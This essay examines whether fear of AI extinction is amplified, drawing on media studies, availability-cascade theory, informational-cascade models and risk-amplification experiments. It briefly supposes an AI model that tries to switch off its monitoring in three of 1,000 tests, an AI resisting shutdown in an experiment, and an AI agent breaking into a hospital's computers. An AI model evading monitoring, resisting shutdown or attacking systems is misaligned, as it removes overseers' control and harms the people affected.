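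Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls the wider phenomenon an "AI panic". In Nielsen's summary, she argues that some journalists divert attention from existing problems, such as discrimination and AI's energy use, by giving prominence to possible human extinction. According to the podcast summary in AI Inside's *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, she also argues that some AI safety organisations spread fear through questionable surveys and media influence. Groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, have given these organisations hundreds of millions of dollars.

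The content studies are strong evidence against a panic across the press, but weaker evidence against one in particular places, because they count a front-page story and a short item on page 20 as one article each. If editors give extinction warnings the most prominent positions, readers could notice them far more than the 3% figure suggests.

The complaint about false balance seems weaker to me. It depends on the evidence overwhelmingly favouring one side, which is what the two sides dispute. The worried side also includes eminent scientists, so a film-maker who wanted to give both sides equal time could easily find qualified people. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026).

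Weiss-Blatt is right that money affects which claims people hear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns about existential risk from AI, pays online creators to cover the subject. One paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total.

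These numbers show that a campaign group can buy a large audience. They also suggest that the message attracts few viewers by itself, since hardly anyone watched it on ControlAI's own channel, and viewers of the sponsored videos may have come mainly for the creators. In this case, millions of views don't prove that people are naturally drawn to claims of doom. But paying for a message doesn't make it false, and AI companies pay for publicity too.

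### What people watch and share

Article counts measure what journalists publish, but what people encounter also depends on how many people view, share or comment on each article. Suppose a site publishes 97 cheerful articles that get 1,000 views each and three articles about doom that get 50,000 each. The doom articles make up 3% of the site's articles but get 61% of its views.

Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* used language models to classify about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos about AI from 2026, and weighted them by views. Together, the videos had more than two billion views. Content that embraced AI exceeded content that opposed it by about three to one. Existential risk made up only 8% of the opposing content, compared with 22% for theft of creative work, 19% for deepfakes and misinformation, and 13% for job losses. If the three-to-one ratio applies to views, about 2% of all views went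 to videos about existential risk.

The ratio exaggerates how favourable the videos are. Memes and visual effects, such as dancing animals, account for 43% of the content embracing AI, and most of them make no claim about AI. Without the memes and effects, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to one and the share for existential risk rises to about 3%. A reader of the article pointed out that a video counts as favourable even if its comment section is full of complaints about "AI slop".

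If few people make videos about existential risk, the topic will have a small share of all views even if each video does unusually well. A low total therefore doesn't rule out high engagement. Older research on video has the same limitation. Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, studied how YouTube videos from 2018 presented AI's threat to society. Videos that gave a balanced account, or described no threat, were the most common. The Decoder describes an early study of TikTok videos about ChatGPT, in which promotional videos reached many more people overall than critical ones. That study compared promotion and criticism of a single product, so it is weak evidence about the appeal of doom claims.

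Some doom claims draw large audiences. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and makes videos about AI risk, reports more than 10 million views for *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video scenario about the near future of AI. Its video about a real incident, in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had about three million. Two videos are far too few to show that viewers generally prefer catastrophic scenarios to real events.

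In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, posted a warning that AI could kill humanity. Fortune reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. By comparison, Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about one million in 48 hours.

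Fortune calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line it quotes from Leike is a complaint that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. That is less alarming than a claim about everyone dying, so the post's smaller audience could be a sign of negativity bias. Sharma's post is harder to explain that way. It was also alarming but drew about a hundredth as many views as Coxon's, so a frightening message is evidently not enough to attract a huge audience.

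Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, suggests that the message had changed less than its audience, which was finally scared enough to believe it. If so, the usual account, in which attention distorts beliefs, is partly backwards, because the post would have gotten its attention from people who were already worried for other reasons, good or bad. One post isn't enough to settle this, because a few early shares by famous accounts can make the difference between one million views and 100 million.

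Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) describes "massive media coverage" after the post and reports doubts from the White House and technology critics about the motives behind the warning. The balance of AI news may have changed since CARMA's latest figures, which end in June 2026. But even if the number of articles mentioning existential risk increased fivefold while all other AI coverage stayed the same, their share would rise only from about 3% to about 13%.

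## How can a belief about a risk grow by feeding on itself?

When a warning spreads widely, people learn that others are taking it seriously. If that makes them more worried and they say so, they give the next person another reason to worry. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, called this an *availability cascade*, a self-reinforcing process in which public repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. Their examples come mostly from US scares about chemicals and other hazards, but the theory applies to any subject that most people know little about first-hand.

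### Two reasons to follow the crowd

Kuran and Sunstein combine two simpler processes. In an *informational cascade*, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. A woman who can't test her tap water might reasonably believe it is unsafe because all her neighbours seem to think so. In a *reputational cascade*, people say what will win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately believe. An official who thinks a waste dump is harmless may express deep concern about it so that voters don't call him callous.

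Each process strengthens the other. Suppose two residents sincerely call a dump dangerous and a third agrees only to avoid an argument. A fourth resident hears three people express worry, can't tell that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely worried. Meanwhile, the availability heuristic makes the danger seem more likely with each retelling, and doubts become harder to recall as the doubters go quiet.

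People who understand this can try to start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them *availability entrepreneurs* and find them among activists, companies, politicians and journalists. Kuran and Sunstein think many of these people, perhaps most, believe what they say, although the term sounds like an accusation of bad faith.

A cascade requires some people's fear to cause fear in others. Public fear can also rise suddenly without a cascade. If a plane crashes and millions of people independently decide that flying is dangerous, they are reacting to the crash.

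### How sensible people reach the wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a large group can go badly wrong even when its members are perfectly rational.

Their model can be applied to a waste dump that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. People take turns announcing which they think it is. Each has done a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and each hears the earlier announcements but not the earlier test results. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the research since then.

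Imagine that the dump is in fact safe. Ann simply announces her test result. Bob can work out what her result was, so he agrees with her if his own test agrees and flips a coin if it doesn't. There are three possible outcomes:

- Both say "safe", with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Both say "dangerous", with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They disagree, with the remaining probability of 2/9.

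If Carol hears "dangerous" twice, she should put the odds of danger at 5 to 2, because two such announcements have a probability of 5/9 when the dump is dangerous and 2/9 when it is safe. If her own test then comes back safe, the odds halve to 5 to 4. Danger is still more likely, so she announces "dangerous" whatever her test result. The fourth person knows this, learns nothing from Carol's announcement, and is therefore in the same position she was, as is everyone who follows.

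If Ann and Bob disagree, their announcements cancel out and Carol is in the same position Ann was. Each new pair is therefore 2.5 times as likely to start a correct cascade as a wrong one. The group eventually settles on the right answer with probability 5/7 (about 71%) and the wrong one with probability 2/7 (about 29%). Ann alone would have been wrong 33% of the time, so a crowd of any size does only slightly better than its first member.

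The group has enough information to avoid this. If 101 people published their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. But after the first few announcements, nobody's result affects what they say, so their announcements don't reveal their results.

Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence when people announce their views in turn. If ten people independently test the dump and all find it dangerous, the odds of danger are 1,024 to 1. If ten people in a row announce that it is dangerous, the odds are only 5 to 2, because the last eight would have said so regardless of their own evidence. An observer who mistakes the announcements for independent tests will be far too confident.

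Cascades like this are also fragile. One public report that the dump is safe, from a source that is right only 60% of the time, would be enough to make the next person go by their own test again. This is true however large the crowd is, because its later members added no evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that a group's judgment can get worse when the person who goes first is slightly better informed. If Ann's test is a little more reliable than everyone else's, Bob follows her even when his own test gives a different result, and so does everyone after him, so the whole group relies on one test. This is a reason to be careful about agreement that forms after a famous expert has spoken.

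Real people sometimes behave this way. In a 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe patients waiting for transplants who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. In experiments, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices over their own information.

The model depends on people having only two options for what to say. The 1992 paper cites a proof that groups generally reach the right answer when members can choose from a continuous range, because small differences in what people say then reveal what they know. So researchers who state a probability of extinction from AI tell others more than researchers who only say whether they are worried. But a listener rarely knows how much of a stated 10% comes from the speaker's own analysis and how much from hearing respected colleagues say 10%.

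### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were built there. The canal overflowed after heavy rain in 1976, and newspapers began to report that residents feared for their health. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements, although the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered those levels unthreatening.

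Lois Gibbs, a housewife who read the stories in June 1978, went door to door organising protests and became the leading availability entrepreneur. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Some scientists soon suggested that people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980 the New York Times covered a leaked study on its front page that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. That month President Carter ordered that another 700 families be moved. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

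Both kinds of cascade appear in this account. Residents who couldn't judge the danger of the chemicals themselves learned to fear them from one another, while officials who doubted the danger had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund by 1994, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that much cheaper campaigns on diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year.

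Later research supports part of that conclusion. In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009) followed 5,052 people from 1979 to 1996 and found 304 cancers, about 5% fewer than expected from rates in the rest of New York State (excluding New York City). They also criticise the chromosome study, which had no control group and tested volunteers. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) could not show any difference in overall death rates.

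But Gensburg and colleagues also describe the landfill as one of the most contaminated hazardous waste sites in the country. Bladder cancer was 44% more common than expected and kidney cancer 48%, though the numbers were small enough that chance could explain both. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, points out that early studies suggested more stillbirths and birth defects, that deaths from heart attacks were higher than expected, and that the residents were still fairly young when the follow-up ended.

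The cancer figures are good evidence against the most frightening claims, such as an ABC television programme's description of the area as a "killing ground", but weaker evidence that the evacuation was a mistake. The follow-up began just as the government was moving people away, so it can't show what would have happened if they had stayed for another 20 years.

### Alar

The second case concerns Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In early 1989 the manufacturer was halfway through a safety study. Rodents given high doses of a substance found in Alar had developed more tumours. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from these results that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would get cancer. The television programme 60 Minutes reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones,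 and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group.

Demand for apples collapsed. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 but announced this too late to calm people. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the environmental group's figure, and a United Nations panel thought even that was too high.

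Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge the competing view, argued by David Rall and Philip Landrigan in the Washington Post, that the case against Alar rested on solid science. The dispute is partly about what counts as a minor risk. The environmental group predicted between 4,700 and 6,200 cases of cancer, while the EPA's final estimate implies roughly 80 to 100 for the same number of children. The risk to each child was so small that a parent had no reason to panic over a glass of juice, but a regulator could reasonably decide that better-looking apples weren't worth 80 cases of childhood cancer. So the ban may have been right even though the cascade made people greatly overestimate the risk.

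### Cascades that draw attention to real problems

Kuran and Sunstein chose cases in which they thought the alarm had outrun the evidence, so their examples can't show how often alarms are false. They also argue that cascades can do a lot of good by overcoming public indifference. In the early 1970s, for example, people bothered by second-hand smoke risked an angry reply if they asked a smoker to move. No one could change that norm alone, however many others privately agreed. Once enough people complained openly, complaining became normal. Kuran and Sunstein think many Americans then came to exaggerate the danger of second-hand smoke, which suggests that a cascade can correct one error and then cause the opposite one.

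They give climate change as another example. If global warming is serious but people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic, those who believe it may keep quiet, and there will never be enough open support for action. An availability entrepreneur who breaks this silence does the public a service, even if the campaign relies more on vivid stories than on careful statistics.

### Is alarm about AI a cascade?

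In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the concept the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. His post opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary. It describes journalists, politicians, activists and experts as people who try to start cascades about their favourite topics. The post doesn't mention AI, but one could easily apply its argument to doom claims, because AI extinction is frightening, few people can assess it for themselves, and organisations such as ControlAI pay to publicise it.

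That would not show that the claims are false. Andreessen himself says that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it has set off a cascade. To use the theory against fears of AI extinction, a critic would need to show that many worried people had copied their worry from others, and that either those who started it had little evidence or doubters were hiding their views. That would be a reason to give a thousand worried people only as much weight as two or three. The critic would still need separate evidence that the risk is low, because even in the model, a crowd caught in a cascade is right 71% of the time.

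A purely informational cascade is less likely in the AI debate than in the model, because many of the people who warn about extinction publish their reasons, so others can examine the argument as well as the conclusion. When people in the model can see each other's evidence, the group eventually gets the answer right. Published reasons help researchers more than the public, since most people who hear that a famous scientist is worried will never read the argument. They also help less if a hundred articles repeat the same three arguments.

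The theory fits claims of economic collapse somewhat better than claims of extinction, because fear can help cause a slump. If investors sell because others are selling, prices fall and companies may cut jobs. Fear of extinction doesn't make AI systems more lethal in any similarly direct way.

### A cascade of dismissal

The same mechanisms can make people ignore a serious danger. Kuran and Sunstein describe someone who is privately convinced of a threat but pretends to be calm for fear of annoying an influential columnist who has dismissed it. If enough people do this, most of society may dismiss a grave risk.

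In a hypothetical group of ten AI researchers, all are privately worried about extinction. The first will say so even if nobody else does, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first researcher were slightly more cautious and also waited for one colleague to speak, nobody would say anything. An outsider would then conclude that none of the ten is worried, even though their private beliefs about AI would be the same as before.

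Dismissal can also spread without any social pressure. Suppose everyone initially puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and each person in turn says publicly whether it is more likely than not. As before, each has a private signal that is right two times in three. A signal pointing to catastrophe raises a person's estimate only to 18%, so the first person answers "no" whichever signal they have. The next person therefore learns nothing from that answer and also says "no", as does everyone else. If the catastrophe were coming, about 67 out of 100 people would have a signal pointing to it, and the signals together would make it nearly certain. Yet the public record would show 100 people who thought it unlikely. Asking each person for a probability instead would reveal the problem immediately.

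Some signs suggest that AI researchers' jobs affect what they say. Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic before speaking out, which fits the idea that worried employees keep quiet. But unusually worried people are also more likely to leave, so those who leave may not represent the colleagues who stay.

Pressure can also push different groups in opposite directions. Kuran and Sunstein describe *local cascades*, which affect one group but not others. Someone at an AI safety organisation who thinks the risk of extinction is 0.1% may not want to seem complacent, while someone on a company's product team who thinks it is 20% may not want to seem hysterical. If both stay silent, each group will look more united than it is, and the public will think the two groups disagree more than they do.

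The theory therefore offers two explanations for the 100 million views of Coxon's post. The post might have started a cascade of alarm, or it might have ended a cascade of dismissal by showing people that others shared a worry they already had. The number of views doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How to tell a cascade from shared evidence

People may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. The most useful way to distinguish this from copying is to collect people's estimates privately before they hear from one another. If 100 researchers who have had little contact each put the risk of extinction at around 5%, they can't be copying each other. If their estimates range from 0.01% to 50% before a discussion that produces no new arguments, and cluster around 5% afterward, copying is the likely cause. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly note that a group may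 do better if its first members all choose before seeing one another's choices.

Anonymous polls, which Kuran and Sunstein recommend, can reveal that people are hiding their views, because respondents don't risk their reputations by answering honestly. But someone who has sincerely copied a belief from others will repeat it in an anonymous poll. If the poll results match what people say publicly, that is evidence against a reputational cascade, but an informational cascade is still possible.

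The timing of changes in opinion can also help show whether people are responding to evidence or to each other. If concern jumps after an experiment in which an AI system resists shutdown, people may be responding to the experiment. If concern keeps rising for months and the only new development is more coverage of how concerned people are, a cascade is more likely. Researchers could test this by showing one group the evidence without anyone's opinion of it, and another group only the opinions. If the second group's estimates change as much as the first group's, other people's opinions are enough to produce the change.

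Another clue is how people respond to modest contrary evidence. A belief that rests on a few early opinions should change easily, while one that rests on a lot of independent evidence should hardly change. This test works less well when reputations are at stake, because people may keep repeating a claim they no longer believe. Kuran and Sunstein think this is why fear of waste dumps outlasted the studies that discredited it.

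None of these tests can give a clear result for AI, because almost everyone who could make an informed estimate has already read the same famous arguments and knows roughly what the best-known researchers think. Even a private estimate may partly copy theirs. Asking people to explain their estimates would help. So would asking what they would believe if they had never heard anyone else's estimate, although few people could answer that reliably.

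## Why does society magnify some risks and play down others?

Availability cascades help explain how fear of Alar spread so fast, but not why the same public worries so little about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and others proposed the *social amplification of risk framework* to cover both kinds of case. *Amplification* happens when people and institutions strengthen the signals about a hazard as they pass them on, so that a risk that experts consider fairly low becomes a major public concern. *Attenuation* is the opposite, and leaves the public comparatively unconcerned about a hazard that experts consider more serious.

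### From a signal to its ripples

The process usually starts with a *signal event*, such as an accident or an alarming discovery, which people treat as a clue to how dangerous something is. News of it then passes through *amplification stations*, which include scientists, public agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends, according to *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022). Each notices only part of the information, interprets it, draws conclusions about the risk and judges it by their own values. Some then change what they do.

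Suppose engineers at an AI company test a model 1,000 times and find that it tries to switch off its monitoring in three of the tests. Their report gives both numbers. A journalist amplifies the finding by leaving out the other 997 tests and writing that the model "rebelled". A campaigner concludes that nobody will be able to control the next model, and a senator accuses the company of betraying the public. The company's press office attenuates the finding by describing it as "three minor glitches".

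Early work on the framework listed four things that can strengthen or weaken a signal: how much information people receive, how much they dispute the facts, how dramatic the message is and what it symbolises. Kasperson and colleagues say researchers hardly examined these until recently. They also say people can amplify a technology's benefits in the same way as its risks. For example, a company acts as an amplification station when it presents a modest improvement in its chatbot as a revolution.

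*Ripple effects* are consequences that go beyond the original harm. House prices may fall near a waste site, insurers may charge more and governments may tighten the rules. One common ripple effect is *stigma*, in which people avoid a place or product because of its bad associations. Ripple effects can also reach other technologies. At UK workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air, participants doubted assurances of safety because they felt experts and politicians had told them the same about fracking.

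Public reactions to a risk sometimes change the hazard itself. For example, when a false rumour about a vaccine leads parents to refuse it, more children catch the disease.

Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework organises evidence and doesn't predict which hazards will alarm people. A critic who says society has "amplified" the risk of AI extinction has therefore described a pattern, and still has to show where and why the amplification happened.

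### Hazards that people ignore

Besides radon, Kasperson and colleagues list car accidents, smoking and electronic cigarettes as hazards that may get too little concern. They suggest that people sometimes play down a risk because it threatens something they value or because they avoid thinking about it carefully. This fits smoking and driving, which people enjoy or depend on. Radon probably needs a different explanation, because people don't enjoy it or depend on it. No company put it in their homes, nobody can photograph it, and its victims fall ill one at a time, so it rarely produces a signal event.

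The US opioid crisis is a more harmful case. Warning signs grew before 2011, but the public response stayed muted, which allowed the crisis to become a national emergency. Later, the media paid more attention and the public started looking for someone to hold accountable. A study that Kasperson and colleagues summarise found that the framework was useful for organising this history but gave too little weight to economic incentives. That gap also matters for AI, because companies that earn money from a technology have a reason to play down its dangers.

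The framework gives reasons to expect society to play down the risk of extinction from AI as well as to magnify it. Kasperson and colleagues describe research on *systemic risks*, which spread through connected systems. People generally play down these risks because they seem distant and ambiguous, and because many people distrust the scientific assessments of them. All of this could apply to extinction from AI. But extinction is also a *dread risk*, one that is uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic, and such risks tend to frighten people far more than their probability would suggest.

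### What happens to a warning as people pass it along

Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier tested parts of the framework in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) by having people pass information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is controversial, along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, but the sense of risk travelled down the chain and grew. People tended to pass on the parts that matched what they already thought, so a group could become more convinced of its original opinion even if the information had supported the opposite one.

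Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, give a simple formula for how each person changes their mind:

*C* = *C*₀ + *α*(*s* − *C*₀)

Here *C*₀ is the person's concern before receiving the message, *C* is their concern afterwards, and *s* is how negative the message is, measured as the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The factor *α* is the message's influence, estimated at 0.45 in the experiment with chains of ten. So people moved a little less than halfway from their own view towards the message.

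This is enough to turn one message into two different ones. Suppose a perfectly balanced report, with *s* at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, reaches a group of worried people who all start at 80. The first reader's concern falls to 66.5. If each person passes on a message exactly as negative as their new opinion, the second person ends up at about 74 and the third at about 77. In a group of unworried people who start at 20, the figures are 33.5, 26 and 23. After a few retellings, the balanced report has almost no influence in either group. Real people's messages don't match their opinions so exactly, but a report on AI risk could easily change in a similar way as it is retold among AI safety campaigners or among software salespeople.

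Popovic and colleagues studied a single link of such a chain by having 146 participants read articles about triclosan and then write a message to inform someone else. In the articles, 36% of statements were negative, 9% were positive and the rest were neutral. In the messages from unstressed participants, 43% were negative and 13% positive. The negative share rose by more percentage points, which Popovic and colleagues emphasise, but the ratio of negative to positive statements fell from 4 to about 3.3. These participants mainly left out neutral statements, which made their messages more emotional but not more one-sided.

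Half the participants first gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of an audience. This stress made them less responsive to the articles. Their concern rose by about 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 in the unstressed group, and only 37% of the statements they passed on were negative. However, participants who *felt* more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages. These mixed results don't support a simple claim that an anxious society amplifies risks.

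Of the chain experiments, *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) is the most relevant to claims of AI extinction. It tested whether dread affects how information changes as people pass it on. Participants received balanced information about either nuclear power, which many people dread, or food additives, which few do, and passed it along chains. The messages became more negative with each retelling, especially for nuclear power. People who knew more about the subject were less affected. Showing participants the original balanced information again did not reduce the bias, so publishing the facts may not correct an exaggerated story.

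In these experiments, though, participants had to pass something on, whereas most people who read an alarming article outside the laboratory tell nobody. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) used the same short stories to compare retelling with sharing. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail, which was neutral in one version and negative, threatening or disgusting in the other. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in chains of three rewrote a story from memory. More of the story survived when it contained the negative or threatening detail, but the disgusting detail made no clear difference.

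In the second experiment, 1,200 people said whether they would share the stories online, either anonymously or with friends. They were more willing to share the negative story than its neutral version, but the threatening detail had no significant effect, and the disgusting detail made people less willing to share anonymously. People may therefore remember threats more readily than they share them online, which would fit the finding from Upworthy that frightening words didn't attract clicks. The evidence is thin because Acerbi used only one story for each kind of detail and asked people what they would share instead of observing what they did share. The experiments also had no hopeful version, so they can't show that bad news spreads more readily than good news.

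### When reassurance outruns the warning

Experiments in which people can lose money show that groups also spread false reassurance. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020), 2,480 people in 108 groups each started an online game with $2. A "disaster" might strike at any moment and take all their money, but players could pay $1 to leave safely. One randomly chosen player in each group knew whether the disaster was coming. Everyone could send "safe" or "danger" signals to four neighbours, and earned a little extra for every other player who made the right choice.

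Of the people who played alone without inside information, 43% left. People in networks left less often, whether or not a disaster was coming, so communication prevented false alarms but also stopped people from escaping real danger. "Safe" signals spread faster than "danger" signals, and whether a signal was true didn't affect how fast it spread.

Each warning affected the person who received it more than each reassurance did, as negativity bias would predict, but players sent so many more reassurances that the group as a whole became too calm. Some players later explained that they took no news as good news and told their neighbours that all was well. So evidence that individuals respond strongly to threats doesn't prove that their society overestimates those threats.

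In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022), 2,786 people played a similar game, most of them for four rounds. When a disaster was coming in the first round, false "safe" signals spread further than true "danger" signals, and only about 20% of players escaped. In later rounds, the danger signals spread further. By the fourth round, the share who escaped had risen by 22 percentage points among people playing alone, 33 points in fixed networks and 47 points in networks where players could choose whom to listen to.

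The players' improvement depended on experience. Shirado copied the networks that players had built by the fourth round and put new people in them, but the newcomers did no better than other beginners. Players also improved less when a different person had the inside information in each round, because they couldn't learn whom to trust.

If AI caused human extinction, there would be no second round in which to learn from it. People could still learn from smaller failures, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers, though these may be a poor guide to extinction. The game also didn't reward players with followers, donations or fame for sending a "danger" signal, whereas someone who warns about AI online can gain all three. This makes the game a better model of colleagues quietly reassuring each other than of social media.

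### How one crisis pushes out another

Society can also play down a risk because something else is in the news. For *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025), Bryce, Dowling and colleagues collected 271,854 articles from 17 US news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Every article contained the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "threat" or "hazard". Most earlier studies had searched for one hazard at a time, so they couldn't show what happened to coverage of the others.

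Bryce and colleagues identified 14 signal events, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Together, these events accounted for only about 3% of the articles. Most news about risk therefore covered more routine subjects, such as crime, investments and injured athletes.

During the pandemic, coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health fell. Bryce and colleagues call this a "crowding out" effect and believe they are the first to document it in this way. Opioids had also received too little attention before 2011. But the effect appeared mainly within health news. Articles about job security and children's education more than tripled because the pandemic affected both. The total amount of risk news rose by 72%, so attention to risk is evidently not a fixed quantity.

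This helps in judging the complaint by Weiss-Blatt and others that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Crowding out is possible, particularly when the same few reporters cover both subjects. But a warning about extinction could also bring new reporters and readers to AI, some of whom may then take an interest in discrimination or fraud. To settle the matter, researchers would need to track both kinds of coverage before and after a major warning. Other news, such as a war or an election, can also crowd out warnings of extinction without any change in the risk. Bryce and colleagues did not test how any of this affected the public's beliefs.

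### Generative AI in South Korea

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, applied the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They collected 56,468 Korean news articles about it from January 2023 to June 2024, along with 68,393 of the most popular reader comments on those articles. They then used software to group the text into topics.

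The largest topics in the articles were mostly about industry, including companies' adoption of AI, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. Kim and Jung describe the comments as more negative, with themes such as the regulation of games, losses from cryptocurrencies and fake news, but they did not measure sentiment. The three largest comment topics were short selling, smartphones and internet companies, so readers seem to have been interested in business too. The topics are also rough, since a comment predicting that machines would keep humans as servants fell under "cryptocurrencies and damages".

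Kim and Jung then scored how closely the wording of each topic matched the definitions of 22 known risks, treating only scores of 0.5 or more as meaningful. The best match in the articles was cybersecurity (0.58), followed by misuse, such as cheating and plagiarism (0.56). In the comments, misuse and disruption of industries came first (both 0.51). The effect on jobs was among the top five risks in the comments but not in the articles.

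Kim and Jung conclude from these differences that the media's influence was limited, because the risks that journalists emphasised didn't always reappear in the comments. This is fairly weak evidence, since an article can make a reader fear cyberattacks even if they comment about share prices, and the analysis didn't follow how comments changed after particular articles. The 22 risks also didn't include extinction. The nearest was "governance", which includes problems with human control over AI and scored about 0.5 in both articles and comments. The study is good evidence that most Korean coverage of generative AI was about business, but it can't show whether anyone amplified the risk of extinction.

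Liu and Zhang (2026) tested the media's influence more directly, with an experiment, in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*. They randomly gave 491 people a message that emphasised either the benefits or the risks of asking generative AI for health advice. Those who read about the risks thought the AI was riskier, but on average they were no less favourable towards using it and no less willing to do so. Measuring only use would therefore have missed the change in beliefs. The risks were wrong answers and overlooked symptoms, so the result applies only loosely to doom claims.

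### Who decides how much concern is too much?

Saying that society has amplified a risk requires knowing how large the risk was to begin with. The sociologist Steve Rayner raised this objection in 1988, arguing that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and everyone else's view as a distortion of it. The same year, Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, asked how anyone could tell whether a particular risk was being amplified.

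A blog post from the James Hutton Institute, *It was like the Titanic*, adds that counting mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter can't show how many mentions would be too many. The choice of word also has political effects. Calling a risk "amplified" discredits the people who worry about it, while calling it "attenuated" is a way to demand more action. The post also describes its author's partner, a statistician but the more nervous flyer of the two, and asks which of them is wrong. Neither may be, because someone can be nervous about flying without overestimating the chance of a crash.

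Experts also disagree with one another. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, give the example of glyphosate, a weedkiller that some expert bodies consider a likely cause of cancer and others don't. The researchers distinguish disagreement about what the evidence means from disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. They also suggest that a technical assessment can be seen as a kind of risk perception that experts have developed to be as objective as possible.

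Defenders of the framework have answered Rayner in two ways. Jerry Busby, Dominic Duckett and others propose giving up the idea of a correct estimate and studying how groups with different views judge one another's reactions. This avoids the objection, but it means no longer asking whether people worry too much or too little. Others keep the original framework and accept its limits. In the study of the opioid crisis, for instance, the researchers concluded that the framework could not determine whether society's response was appropriate.

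How much the objection matters depends on the evidence about the hazard. Researchers have counted deaths from smoking for decades, so we can safely say that people once worried about it too little. Some harms from AI, such as money lost to fraud, could be measured in a similar way. But there are no past cases of human extinction to count, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude.

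Suppose the public puts the chance of AI extinction at 1%. An expert who puts it at 0.01% will think society has magnified the risk a hundredfold, while one who puts it at 20% will think society has played it down by a factor of 20. Averaging the two expert estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average is about 10%, which would mean the public is far too calm. The geometric average, a common alternative when numbers differ by large factors, is about 0.45%, which would mean the public is too worried.

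AI experts are part of this process too. The framework counts scientists as amplification stations, and AI researchers read the same headlines and viral posts as everyone else. Their estimates may therefore already include some of the distortion a critic wants to measure with them.

Even without knowing the true risk, researchers can still check how a message changes by comparing each version with the one before it, as the chain experiments do. For example, "the model rebelled" leaves out 997 uneventful tests. But this comparison shows only how the story changed after the engineers wrote their report, and the engineers themselves may have been too calm or too worried.

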